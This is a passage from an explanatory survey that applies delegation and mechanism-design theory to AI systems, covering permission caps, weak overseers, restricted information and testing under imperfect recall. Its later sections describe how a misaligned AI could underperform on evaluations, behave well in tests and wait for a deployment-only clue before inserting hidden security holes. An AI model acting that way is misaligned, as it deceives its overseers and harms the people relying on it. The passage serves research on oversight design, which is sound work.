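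To set the basic threshold, the principal needs to know how the options' values to her are distributed and how many options the agent examines, but not what the agent wants. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) notes that with one agent, no rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee a fixed share of the best value. If the principal doesn't know whether good options are worth tens or thousands of dollars, her threshold may accept every option or reject them all.

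Competition among delegates can reduce the principal's need to know the distribution. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a version in which several delegates make proposals and only the delegate whose proposal the principal accepts gains anything. If the delegates are alike and know all the options, she can secure a fixed share of the best value without knowing the distribution. A principal who deals with the same delegate repeatedly can instead learn the distribution from experience.

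### Not knowing how likely each state is

In delegated search, the principal knows the distribution but not the delegate's preferences. McGovern and colleagues study the opposite case. In the standard example, the principal wants the action to equal the state $s$ and the delegate wants $s+b$. Here she knows his bias $b$ but knows nothing about how likely each state is, so she can't work out the best cap. She judges each rule by its expected loss under the worst possible distribution, which equals its loss in the worst state.

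Without lotteries, the principal should give the delegate full freedom when his bias $b$ is below 1/2 and permit only the action 1/2 when it is above 1/2. Her worst loss is $b^2$ under full freedom and 1/4 when she permits only that action. A partial restriction does no better than full freedom if the delegate still uses more than one action, because at some state he moves to an action at least $b$ above what she wants, which makes her worst loss at least $b^2$.

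The principal can do better with lotteries, which let her respond to each report with a random action. McGovern and colleagues find the best rule for a principal who can use them.

| Bias | Worst loss without lotteries | Worst loss with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 |
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| 1 or more | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the bias is 0.5, a delegate who reports a state of 0 gets the action 0.408 for certain. If he reports any state above 0.5, he gets a lottery over actions with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. As the report rises from 0 to 0.5, the average action and the risk both increase. Because the delegate dislikes risk, the principal can respond to higher reports with higher average actions without encouraging him to exaggerate.

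Once the bias reaches 1, the principal should permit only the action 1/2. A delegate with a bias of exactly 1 wants the same action in state 0 as the principal wants in state 1. He will report state 0 honestly only if he likes its outcome at least as much as the outcome for state 1. But then the principal would rank the two outcomes the same way in state 1, so she gains nothing by offering both. A larger bias makes the problem worse. More generally, permitting a single action is best whenever every action the delegate might want is at least as high as every action the principal might want.

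If the delegate's bias varies with the state, the best rule can have up to three parts. The principal gives the delegate his favourite action where they nearly agree, uses a different lottery over actions for each report where they disagree more, and uses a single lottery for all the most extreme reports. If the delegate reacts too little to the state, she may need a lottery even where they agree exactly. Without the lottery, he would be tempted to report that state when the true state is nearby.

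The lottery rule gives the best guarantee of any procedure, but it can do poorly on average. If the bias is 0.5 and the states are uniformly distributed, the principal's average loss is about 0.146 under the lottery rule, compared with 0.083 from allowing only the action 1/2. A principal with good reason to think the states are evenly spread would therefore do better with the single action. The lottery rule also requires her to know the delegate's preferences in every state and, like any random rule, requires the draw to be conducted honestly.

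### When checking is costly

The threshold rule for delegated search relies on the principal seeing what a proposal is worth. If she can't, the delegate can claim that his favourite option meets the threshold. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), she can pay a fee for each option she wants to check. She can check several options, or accept one without checking. She may also have to pay to consult the delegate.

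Suppose there are 100 options, each worth $100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, and checking one costs $2. On her own, the principal would do best to pick an option without checking it. She would get $1 on average, which is less than the cost of a check. If she instead asks the delegate for one proposal and checks it, he can gain only by proposing an option worth $100. Assuming he proposes nothing when there is no such option, she gets about $62 on average.

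If each check cost $100, it could never pay for itself. No rule would then guarantee the principal more than $1 on average, although the best option would still be worth about $63. A rule therefore can't guarantee a fixed share of the best value, which the threshold does when checking is free. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instead compare their rule with the best non-random rule for a principal who faces the same checking costs and the least helpful delegate.

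Under their rule for free consultation, the principal chooses between two plans. She can take the option with the highest average value, $A$, without checking it. Or she can ask for one proposal, check it, and accept it if its value minus the cost of checking passes a threshold. Let $B$ be the average of the best value after subtracting the cost of checking, with negative results counted as zero. By the same argument as before, the second plan gives her at least $B/2$.

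Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than $A+B$. The larger of $A$ and $B/2$ is at least a third of that sum, so choosing the better plan guarantees the principal at least a third of what the best rule could. If every option costs the same to check, the guarantee rises to a half. The principal needs to know the checking costs and how each option's value to her is distributed, but not the delegate's preferences.

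The guarantee of one third can't be improved without changing the rule. Suppose two options each have a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000, and the principal can check them for free. A third option is certain to be worth $100 but costs $100 to check. The first plan guarantees $100 and the second $99.50, so under the rule she takes the third option without checking it. She would get about $297 on average by checking the first two herself and taking the third only if both were worthless.

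A fee for consulting the delegate weakens the guarantee. If the fee is a quarter of $B$, the guarantee falls to a quarter of what the best rule could achieve, and it disappears as the fee approaches half of $B$. If the fee is high enough, the principal can again secure close to half of what the best rule could achieve by searching without the delegate. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave open the cases in between and whether she could do better by checking at random, which might change what the delegate chooses to tell her.

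## Setting permissions and rewards for an AI system with unknown aims

In most of the models so far, the principal was unsure what the delegate knew or wanted, but she knew what he could do. With an AI system, she may be unsure of all three. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to such systems. The paper is preliminary and purely theoretical, and its main examples build on the standard delegation example with quadratic losses.

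### What it means for an AI system to want something

Bergemann and colleagues treat AI systems the way an economist designing an auction treats bidders, without needing to know how their brains work. They offer three readings of "preferences". Literally, a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. Metaphorically, they are a compact description of consistent behaviour, because a system whose choices are stable enough acts as if it were maximising some payoff. Preferences can also serve as a benchmark for future systems, since market competition may penalise systems whose choices contradict each other.

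The metaphorical reading has some empirical support. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that choices between pairs of options were more consistent in larger models. But measured preferences can change with the prompt, so the theory describes a system under particular instructions.

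The theory can apply even to a system that doesn't understand its situation. If developers keep retraining or discarding systems that do badly in tests, the ones that remain may behave as if they had anticipated the tests. But the theory requires a system's behaviour to respond to incentives, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) reports that Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute questions whether it will. In the same article, Morris says that AI systems are not rational, but that treating them as if they were could still help people predict and control them.

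### Aims, abilities and information

A system's type consists of its payoffs, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs about the state, and the quality of the signal it will receive before acting. The principal can't predict what a system will do under a given rule from its aims alone. A spending limit has no effect on a system that can't operate the payment software, and a system with harmless aims may still approve a fraudulent payment if it can't recognise one.

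The principal first commits to a rule that attaches a reward to each action. The rewards may depend on a report from the system, and a reward of minus infinity forbids the action. The system, which knows its type, then makes its report, which can be a literal statement, a test score, an interview or a record of past behaviour. Finally, the system receives its signal and acts.

In Thereze and Vaidya's model, the agent's choice from the menu settled the outcome. Here the system still has to act after the principal has responded to its report, so it could misreport its type and then also depart from what the principal recommends for the type it claimed to be. A rule has to make this combined deviation unprofitable. Let $x_t(z)$ be the action that the principal wants from type $t$ after signal $z$, and let $r_t$ be the rewards that follow a report of $t$. For every type $t'$ that $t$ can pass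 for, and every way $d(z)$ of choosing among the actions that $t$ can take,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[u_t(x_t(z),s)+r_t(x_t(z))\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[u_t(d(z),s)+r_{t'}(d(z))\right].$$

### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

A system can deliberately underperform on a test, but it can't solve problems that are beyond it. The inequality therefore only has to hold for reports that the system can back up, so the principal can achieve more outcomes than she could if any system could make any claim.

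The revelation principle still holds, but its proof must now also show that a false report gives a system no new options. Bergemann and colleagues ensure this by assuming that if one system can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third.

Without this assumption, the principle could fail. Suppose a strong system can pass for a middling one, and a middling one for a weak one, but the strong system can't pass for the weak one. A procedure might give the middling system generous permissions when it passes for the weak one. The truthful version of that procedure would give those permissions to any system that reports itself as middling, so the strong system could claim them too. The assumption is reasonable for test results, which a system can withhold but not forge.

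### Obedience and honesty

Suppose an AI system checks payments and can tell which ones are fraudulent. The principal sees only whether the system approves or blocks each payment. She wants it to approve legitimate payments and block fraudulent ones, but the system gains from every approval.

| Gain from approving | A sound payment | A fraudulent payment | Can a reward for blocking work? |
|---|---|---|---|
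| First system | 5 | 3 | Yes, a reward of 4 |
| Second system | 3 | 5 | No |

With a reward of 4 for blocking, the first system approves sound payments and blocks fraudulent ones. The second system blocks fraudulent payments only if the reward is at least 5, and it then blocks sound ones too. The principal can use the reward to correct a system that favors approval too strongly, but not one that favors approval more strongly for fraudulent payments than for sound ones.

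In general, obedience requires that the system could not gain, in total, from swapping the actions assigned to different signals. If $U_t(x,z)$ is its expected payoff from action $x$ after signal $z$, then every cycle of signals $z_1,\dots,z_K$, with $z_{K+1}=z_1$, must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[U_t(x_t(z_k),z_k)-U_t(x_t(z_{k+1}),z_k)\right]\ge0.$$

For the first payment system, the sum is $5-3=2$. For the second it is $3-5=-2$.

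Honesty requires a similar test across types, which compares what each type would get from the rewards meant for the others if it chose its best action under each. The test only needs to cover cycles of claims that the systems can actually make. If one system is strictly more capable than another, there is no such cycle, because the weaker system can't pass for the stronger one. The principal can then secure honesty by adding a flat reward for the higher score, which the weaker system can't claim. The test matters when systems have the same abilities but different aims, since each can pass for the other.

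Bergemann and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient when rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state. A computer can quickly check whether a given policy meets them, but finding the best policy is generally harder. A principal who could observe both the action and the state exactly would avoid this difficulty, because she could set a reward for every combination.

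### Setting a cap after an evaluation

Now suppose the principal can only permit or forbid actions. A system's capability is the highest action it can take, and its bias depends on its capability in a way she knows. She evaluates the system and sets a cap on its actions based on its score. A system will show its full capability only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap.

Bergemann and colleagues assume a continuous range of capabilities, but the table applies their payoff formula to two equally likely systems. The weaker system can take actions up to 0.8, and the stronger one up to 1.

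| | Stronger system is less biased | Stronger system is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the weaker system | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bias of the stronger system | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Best cap for the weaker system if she knows its type | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Best cap for the stronger system if she knows its type | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average loss if she knows the type | 0.0417 | 0.0423 |
| Average loss with an evaluation | 0.0417 | 0.0468 |
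| Average loss with one common cap | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |

When the stronger system is less biased, the principal can set each cap as if she knew the system's type. The weaker system would like a cap of 0.9 but can't pass the test required for it, and the stronger system has no reason to settle for 0.6. The ability test therefore also separates the systems by their aims.

When the stronger system is more biased, the principal wants to give it the tighter cap, but it could avoid that cap by scoring as low as the weaker system. Her best option is a common cap of about 0.708, so the evaluation does not help her. If she ignored this and set caps of 0.8 for the weaker system and 0.6 for the stronger, both would end up with 0.8, and her average loss would rise to 0.049, which is worse than if she had not evaluated them at all.

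This failure arises only when the principal can offer nothing except permissions. The stronger system's payoff is about 0.099 higher under a cap of 0.8 than under a cap of 0.6. If the principal could add a flat reward of 0.1 for the higher score, the system would show its ability and accept the tighter cap, and her loss would fall to 0.0423. Bergemann and colleagues don't work out this case, but the result follows from their condition for honesty.

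Bias may also rise with capability over one range and fall over another. If the second column had a third system, more capable than the other two and with a bias of 0.1, that system could prove its ability and receive a cap of 0.9, while the other two would still share a cap of about 0.708. The general rule fits a curve, which must never rise with capability, to the systems' squared biases, subject to the limits of what each system can do. Each system's cap is one minus the square root of the curve's value at its capability.

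The principal has to know how bias varies with capability, and she would choose the wrong rule if she mistook one column of the table for the other. Bergemann and colleagues consider only caps in this example. They acknowledge that other permitted sets can sometimes do better, although caps came close to the best in their simulations.

### A smaller bias or a better-known one

In a second example, every system can take every action, so tests of ability reveal nothing and each type can pass for any other. Offering different sets of permitted actions doesn't help, because the more biased systems would choose the looser sets. Let $\bar b$ be the average bias and $\sigma^2$ its variance. As long as no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best rule is a single cap at

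$$c^*=1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2},$$

and the principal's loss is

$$\left(\bar b^2+\sigma^2\right)-\frac23\left(\bar b^2+\sigma^2\right)^{3/2}-\frac23\,\mathbb{E}[b^3].$$

Suppose she can choose between two training methods. The first always produces a bias of 0.3. The second produces a bias of 0.05 or 0.45 with equal probability, so it is better on average but less predictable.

| | Bias always 0.3 | Bias 0.05 or 0.45 |
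|---|---|---|
| Loss with full freedom | 0.0900 | 0.1025 |
| Best cap | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| Loss with the best cap | 0.0540 | 0.0502 |

She should choose the predictable method if she gives the system full freedom, but the other one if she sets the best cap, because the cap limits the harm from a bias of 0.45 while leaving a system with a bias of 0.05 mostly free. Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern when the principal chooses from a continuous range of training methods. In their numerical example, a principal who sets no cap picks an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while one who sets the best cap picks a lower average of about 0.28 with a higher standard deviation of 0.20.

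The cap depends on the average bias and the variance only through the sum $\bar b^2+\sigma^2$. But for symmetric distributions, reducing one makes it more valuable to reduce the other. A less biased system gets a looser cap, which leaves more room for unpredictable behaviour to do harm.

Bergemann and colleagues call a low variance "interpretability" and find that it can have negative value. With an average bias of 0.35, the principal's loss is 0.0653 if the bias is certain and 0.0648 if it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.45. The negative value comes from comparing systems with different possible biases. Learning the bias of a particular system can't hurt a principal who is free to adjust the cap. If she could find out whether the second system's bias was 0.25 or 0.45, she would set the cap at 0.75 or 0.55 respectively, and her average loss would fall to 0.0613.

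### Using one system to discipline another

With several systems, the principal can use what each knows about the others. Suppose the state is high or low with equal probability. If it is high, two systems both receive a good signal. If it is low, one of them, chosen at random, receives a bad signal and the other a good one. The principal wants both to take the high action only when the state is high, but each system always prefers the high action.

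A system with a good signal assigns probability 2/3 to the other system's signal being good, and a system with a bad signal assigns probability 1. The principal treats each report as a prediction of the other system's report and scores its accuracy. Under the standard quadratic score, honesty gives a system with a good signal an expected score of 5/9, compared with 3/9 for lying, and gives a system with a bad signal 9/9, compared with 7/9. The principal then forbids every action except the one the reports call for, and sets a reward that cancels each system's preference for the high action.

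With large enough rewards, this method can secure any outcome the systems can carry out, provided that each type of system has different beliefs about the others and the principal knows what each type believes. Newsroom America reports Morris's view that AI systems understand very well what other AI systems can achieve. This could make cross-checking practical, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem's assumptions about beliefs.

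A different method makes the systems' rewards depend on each other's actions. Suppose two systems both know the state and have equal and opposite biases, and each takes its own action. The principal knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are. If she penalizes each system by 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions, systems with biases of 0.2 and −0.2 will miss the state by 0.02. A larger penalty would bring their actions closer to the state. Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any known relation in which one bias falls as the other rises. The relation is essential because two systems that both had a bias of 0.2 would choose the same action and incur no penalty, while both missed the state by 0.2.

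### A weak overseer

In the case closest to menu restriction, a principal relies on a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. The overseer is the delegate, and the stronger system is the agent. The overseer can't do the task and doesn't see the state $s$, but it sees the stronger system's bias $b$, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The overseer may also have its own bias $w$, and prefer the action $s+w$.

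The principal can give the overseer three levels of authority:

- It can allow the stronger system to act freely or block it, in which case the action is fixed at 1/2.
- It can choose a set of permitted actions, from which the stronger system picks one.
- It can choose a reward for each action.

Each level includes all the options of the previous level, so more authority never makes the overseer worse off, though it may hurt the principal. The table shows the principal's loss when the overseer has a bias of 0.1.

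| Overseer's authority | Stronger system has no bias | Stronger system has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Choose a permitted set | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Choose a reward schedule | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

An overseer that can only allow or block will allow both systems. The principal would rather block the one with a bias of 0.3, since her loss is only 0.0833 if the action is fixed at 1/2. But the overseer wants higher actions than she does, so it blocks a system only if that system's bias is above about 0.41.

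If the untrusted agent can choose a permitted set of actions, it caps the biased system at 0.9, while the principal would have chosen a cap of 0.7. It also sets a floor of 0.2 for the unbiased system, which pushes some of that system's actions above what the principal wants.

With a reward schedule, the overseer can get exactly the action it wants by attaching a reward of $-2(b-w)x$ to each action $x$. Because payoffs are quadratic, this shifts the stronger system's favourite action from $s+b$ to $s+w$. The principal then loses $w^2$, whatever the stronger system's bias $b$.

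The best level of authority therefore depends on how likely the system is to be biased and how biased the overseer is. With these two possible systems and an overseer bias of 0.1, she should let the overseer choose only whether to allow or block if the chance of a biased system is below about 9 per cent. She should let it choose permitted sets if the chance is between about 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards if the chance is higher. If the chance is 5 per cent, she should let the overseer choose rewards when its bias is below about 0.058, permitted sets when its bias is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and only whether to allow or block when its bias is higher.

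All three levels have counterparts in AI research. In one control method, a trusted monitor decides whether to use an untrusted model's output or use a trusted model's instead. Some software restricts which tools a system may use. Bergemann and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who had a second model criticise the acting model's work before a judge set the training reward. This reduced attempts to game the reward.

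### Restricting the schedules the overseer may choose

The principal can do better than any of the three levels by letting the overseer choose rewards only from a list. Each schedule on the list is designed for one possible bias, $\hat b$, and the overseer picks the schedule to apply. Ordinary actions run from 0 to 1, and there are also two extreme actions, $\bar x$ and $1-\bar x$. The rewards are

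$$r_{\hat b}(x)=\begin{cases}-2\hat b\,x & \text{if } 0\le x\le 1,\\[2pt](\bar x-1)^2-2\hat b\,\bar x & \text{if } x=\bar x,\\[2pt](\bar x-1)^2-2\hat b\,(1-\bar x) & \text{if } x=1-\bar x,\end{cases}$$

and every other action is off limits.

The first line cancels a bias of $\hat b$, so a system with a bias of $b$ behaves as if its bias were $b-\hat b$. If the overseer picks the schedule for the true bias, the system chooses $x=s$. But without the other two lines, an overseer with a bias of 0.1 would pick the schedule for 0.2 when the true bias was 0.3, because the system would then act as if its bias were 0.1, as the overseer wants.

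The extreme actions, $\bar x$ and $1-\bar x$, remove this temptation. Their rewards are set so that the stronger system takes $\bar x$ exactly when its remaining bias makes it prefer an action above 1, and $1-\bar x$ exactly when the bias makes it prefer one below 0. If the overseer picks the right schedule, the system takes neither extreme action.

Suppose $\bar x=1.8$, so that the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8. If the overseer picks the schedule for a bias of 0.2 when the true bias is 0.3, the system's preferred action exceeds 1 whenever the state is above 0.9, and it then chooses 1.8. The overseer's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.056. Even the schedule for 0.29 would raise the loss to 0.013. If the overseer overstates the bias instead, the system chooses −0.8 in the lowest states.

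The principal doesn't need to know either bias, but she does need a limit $\bar w$ on the size of the overseer's bias. She then chooses

$$\bar x>1+\bar w+\sqrt{\bar w^2+2\bar w},$$

which is about 1.56 when $\bar w=0.1$. The overseer's gain from a false choice depends on its own bias, while its loss from an extreme action grows with the square of the distance. A distant enough action therefore deters every overseer within the limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the right schedule is the overseer's only best choice, and that the action then equals the state, apart from ties with probability zero.

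The extreme actions work like the quarter cover that nobody bought in the insurance example. The principal avoids the loss from the two-version example because neither system can refuse to take part and she gives up nothing by granting rewards.

### Which assumptions hold for present systems

The principal has to commit to her rule. Developers publish policies that tie a model's release to its test results, and Bergemann and colleagues treat these as real examples of such rules. But developers can revise their own policies. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, find that without commitment, testing helps only if the AI system has imperfect recall.

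Prohibitions are the most realistic of the instruments, because software can block a payment or a tool. Rewards are harder to interpret, because the model adds them to fixed preferences, whereas training changes the preferences themselves, at least on the literal reading. A system in use usually receives no reward for each action, so the list of reward schedules fits training better than deployment. Even in training, someone has to observe each action accurately enough to reward it. A LessWrong post on a related approach, *alignment as equilibrium design*, notes that if we want good behaviour that nobody can check, we also face the problem of how training generalises.

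The construction also requires the overseer to see the stronger system's bias exactly, which no current monitor can do. Suppose an honest overseer misjudges the bias by 0.02. With $\bar x=1.8$, the stronger system takes an extreme action in 2 per cent of states, and the principal's loss is about 0.0135. If she had instead let an overseer with a bias of 0.1 choose any rewards, she would have lost about 0.010 on average, even with errors of the same size. The extreme actions that keep the overseer honest also increase the loss from its mistakes. If such an action could do irreversible harm, she could not safely permit it.

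The correction is simple with quadratic payoffs because a reward proportional to the action cancels a constant bias. The more important assumption is that every possible system wants higher actions in higher states. A system with the opposite preference would be like the one that gained most from approving fraudulent payments, and no reward based only on its action could make it choose higher actions in higher states.

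Finally, the systems in the model act only once. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, a response by an economist who works on electricity markets, objects that the model fixes the designer's beliefs and lets nobody revise the rules. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, develops a version in which later permissions depend on earlier behaviour. Future access can then serve as a reward, which is easier to arrange for a system in use than a payment for each action. But the principal has to commit to a rule for these revisions. If she instead tightens the cap whenever a system proves capable, she recreates the ratchet effect, and a capable system again has a reason to score low.

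## Limiting what an AI system is told, and testing it

The evaluation in the previous section measured ability, which a system can hide but not fake. Good conduct is easier to fake, because a system that doesn't share the principal's aims can behave well until she relies on it. If she needs only its advice, she can protect herself by limiting what it sees. If she needs it to act, she can test it first while keeping it from knowing which actions count.

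### Choosing what the system sees

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a principal who decides which patients a hospital treats. Her payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She knows how many patients need treatment and how many have each attribute, such as a certain pattern of irregular heartbeats, but not how the attributes relate to the need for treatment.

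For any attribute she reveals, the AI system can work out what share of the patients with and without it need treatment. The system reports a share for each group, and she treats each group whose reported share is at least half. The system's objective is the same as hers if it is aligned and the opposite if it is misaligned. Her only check on the report is that the shares must average out to the overall share of patients who need treatment.

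Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and she reveals an attribute that 40 per cent of all patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this. She treats them and gains 0.4 per patient on average. But a misaligned system could give her the report in the last row.

| | Patients with the attribute | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
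| Share of all patients | 40% | 60% |
| True share who need treatment | 100% | 0% |
| Share the misaligned system reports | 0% | 67% |

She then treats the 60 per cent who don't need treatment and loses 0.6. The report is consistent with everything she knows, since two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent.

A rarer attribute limits the harm. Suppose she reveals one that only 19 per cent of patients have. To get the other 81 per cent treated, the system would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which is at least 40.5 per cent of all patients. She knows the true figure is 40 per cent, so the system can mislead her only about the 19 per cent. She gains at most 0.19, if they all need treatment, and loses at most 0.19, if none of them do.

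### The best case against the worst

Each attribute gives the principal one best-case payoff and one worst-case payoff. The efficient frontier consists of the pairs in which she can't improve one payoff without worsening the other. When 40 per cent need treatment, the frontier runs through three points.

| What she reveals | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that marks just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
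| An attribute that marks 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

If she reveals the rarer attribute instead of nothing, she risks as much as she stands to gain. If she reveals the 40 per cent attribute instead of the rarer one, she risks twice what she stands to gain. Suppose she puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the worst case and the rest on the best case. She should then reveal the 40 per cent attribute when $\alpha$ is below 1/3, the rarer one when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing when it is above 1/2. The weight can stand for the chance that the system is misaligned, although the best case also assumes that the attribute predicts need as well as possible.

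The bend disappears when few patients need treatment. If only 30 per cent do and the attribute marks 30 per cent, a misaligned system can't get the other 70 per cent treated, because half of them would already be 35 per cent of all patients. The worst case is then −0.3 and the best case 0.3, so the frontier is a straight line. In general, when the attribute is as common as the need, $p$, the system can turn the principal towards the wrong group only if

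$$p\ge\frac{1-p}{2},$$

which means that $p$ is at least 1/3. The same reasoning applies in reverse when more than 2/3 need treatment. She would then treat everyone by default, and the danger is that the system talks her out of treating some of them.

A hospital usually knows enough to sort its patients into groups with different needs. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with two groups, in which 65 and 52 per cent of patients need treatment. The table shows the best and then the worst outcome the hospital can get in each group.

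| What she reveals | 65% need treatment | 52% need treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| A rare attribute | 0.60 / 0 | 0.08 / 0 |
| A common attribute | 0.65 / −0.35 | 0.52 / −0.48 |

In the first group, switching to the rare attribute leaves her only 0.05 worse off in the best case and 0.35 better off in the worst, so she should switch once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/8. In the second group, switching leaves her 0.44 worse off in the best case and 0.48 better off in the worst, so she should switch only once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.48. The rare attribute has to mark fewer than 4 per cent of that group, so even an aligned system can contribute little. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, she reveals nothing about either group.

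She can sometimes improve these terms by choosing an attribute whose meaning she partly knows. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and she is sure that this includes at least a fifth of those with the attribute and at least a fifth of those without it. If the attribute marks 12.5 per cent of patients, the best case is 0.125 and the worst is only −0.075, because at least a fifth of the marked patients need treatment even then. With attributes of this kind, she keeps using the system under Fudenberg and Liang's formula until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.71, instead of 0.5.

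Hiding attributes works much like restricting a menu. Showing the delegate a single yes-or-no attribute leaves four possible plans: treat everyone, treat nobody, treat only the patients with the attribute, or treat only those without it. The person delegating then rules out some of these using what she knows about the overall need. As with a menu, she has to fix the available plans before she knows which type of delegate she has.

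A delegate with a menu makes the deal himself, whereas this system only advises the principal, who decides. Making the final decision doesn't always help her. In the first example, a fixed rule never to treat the larger group would have raised her worst case from −0.6 to −0.4 and left the best case at 0.4. The model doesn't allow such a rule, because in it she treats any group whose reported need is high enough.

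### Tests that a system cannot recognise

An adviser's power depends on what it knows, but a system that acts for the principal can do harm with very little information. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen consider such a system in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*. The principal can only test the system and then decide whether to deploy it. She can't limit its actions or punish it.

In each test, and again in the real task, the system takes either a good action or a bad one. If she deploys it, she gains $G$ from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned system gains $R$ from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Nobody gains or loses anything in a test, or if she doesn't deploy the system.

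A misaligned system that can recognise tests will pass them all and then take the bad action, so the tests are useless. Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like the real task and that the system remembers nothing from one to the next. The principal can arrange the forgetting by running fresh copies. Since every occasion looks the same to the system, all it can choose is a single probability $p$ of taking the good action. If she deploys it only after $N$ good actions in $N$ tests, a misaligned system expects

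$$p^N\left[R-(R+1)p\right],$$

which is highest at

$$p^*=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

The AI randomizes between behaving well and behaving badly, because always behaving well would lead to a deployment it doesn't want and always behaving badly would keep it from being deployed at all. The principal may then catch it behaving badly in a test, which Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen call the screening effect. If she doesn't, it may still behave well in the real task, which they call the disciplining effect.

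| Number of tests | Good actions if $R=1$ | Chance of passing if $R=1$ | Good actions if $R=9$ | Chance of passing if $R=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | Almost 0 | 88% | 0.2% |

Adding tests always makes a misaligned system more likely to be caught. The system behaves better when it faces more tests, so it is less likely to fail any one of them, but the principal's extra chances to catch it always outweigh this. A system with more to gain from deployment is more patient, so exposing it takes more tests. To bring its chance of passing below 1 per cent, the principal needs 6 tests if $R=1$ and 35 if $R=9$.

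### When more tests don't catch more systems

This screening method relies on the system disliking good actions so much that it would rather not be deployed than take them. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues consider a coding assistant that gains only from writing code with security holes, so it is indifferent between writing secure code and not being deployed. A company will use it 10,000 times if it passes 1,000 tests. Its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, it adds about 10 security holes.

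If the company ran 10,000 tests, the system would respond by misbehaving a tenth as often, so its chance of passing would stay at 37 per cent. But the company could then expect about one security hole instead of ten.

If the system would rather behave well in real use than not be deployed, enough tests can make it behave well every time. Suppose it values a good action at a hundredth of what it gains from a bad one. Then 99 tests are enough, because even a small risk of failing them would outweigh what it could gain from a bad action.

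### Catching a system or putting up with it

Sometimes the principal would do better to deploy a misaligned system. When $R=9$, such a system will accept deployment if it has to take the good action at most 90 per cent of the time. If $G=1$, a system that does so 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 to her, compared with 1 for an aligned one. She can induce this behaviour by running many tests and setting a pass mark just below 90 per cent. If half of all systems are misaligned, she averages close to 0.9, whereas catching every misaligned system would give her only 0.5.

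She can get a payoff above 0.5 only if she commits to the pass mark. A system that behaves well 90 per cent of the time is worth deploying whatever its test results, so she would be tempted to ignore the results. A system that expected this would have no reason to behave well.

The principal could also use a system that remembers its tests if she keeps the number of tests secret. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99 at random and deploys the system after that many good results. A misaligned system does best to take the bad action immediately, so she catches it 99 per cent of the time. But if she draws 0, she has to deploy the system without testing it. A principal who suspects that most systems are misaligned would refuse, and the scheme stops working once the system expects her to refuse. She never has to deploy a forgetful system untested, so screening forgetful systems doesn't require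 her to commit to a rule in advance.

### Partial clues

Tests do not have to look exactly like real tasks. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that enough tests will expose a misaligned system even if it sees clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue that appears in real use also sometimes appears in tests. Deployment is worthless to such a system unless it misbehaves after some clue, and with enough tests the principal will see what it does after that clue.

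The result fails if a clue appears only in real use. The coding assistant could then behave perfectly until it sees the clue, and no number of tests would catch it. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as waiting for a green flag. Under their payoffs, the assistant prefers this plan whenever the chance of seeing such a clue in a given real task is at least

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

After 1,000 tests, a clue in one real task out of 1,000 is enough to make waiting attractive. More tests make matters worse here because they lower that threshold.

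Clues that appear only in tests do less damage. The system behaves well whenever it sees one, so the principal learns nothing from those tests, but she can still learn from tests without such clues.

She also has to be able to recognise a bad action. If the assistant can write a security hole that looks like an honest mistake, or that nobody notices, it can pass every test while doing harm. The method therefore suits tasks that she can imitate convincingly and whose results she can check. Long projects with delayed results often meet neither condition.

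### Whether current systems recognise tests

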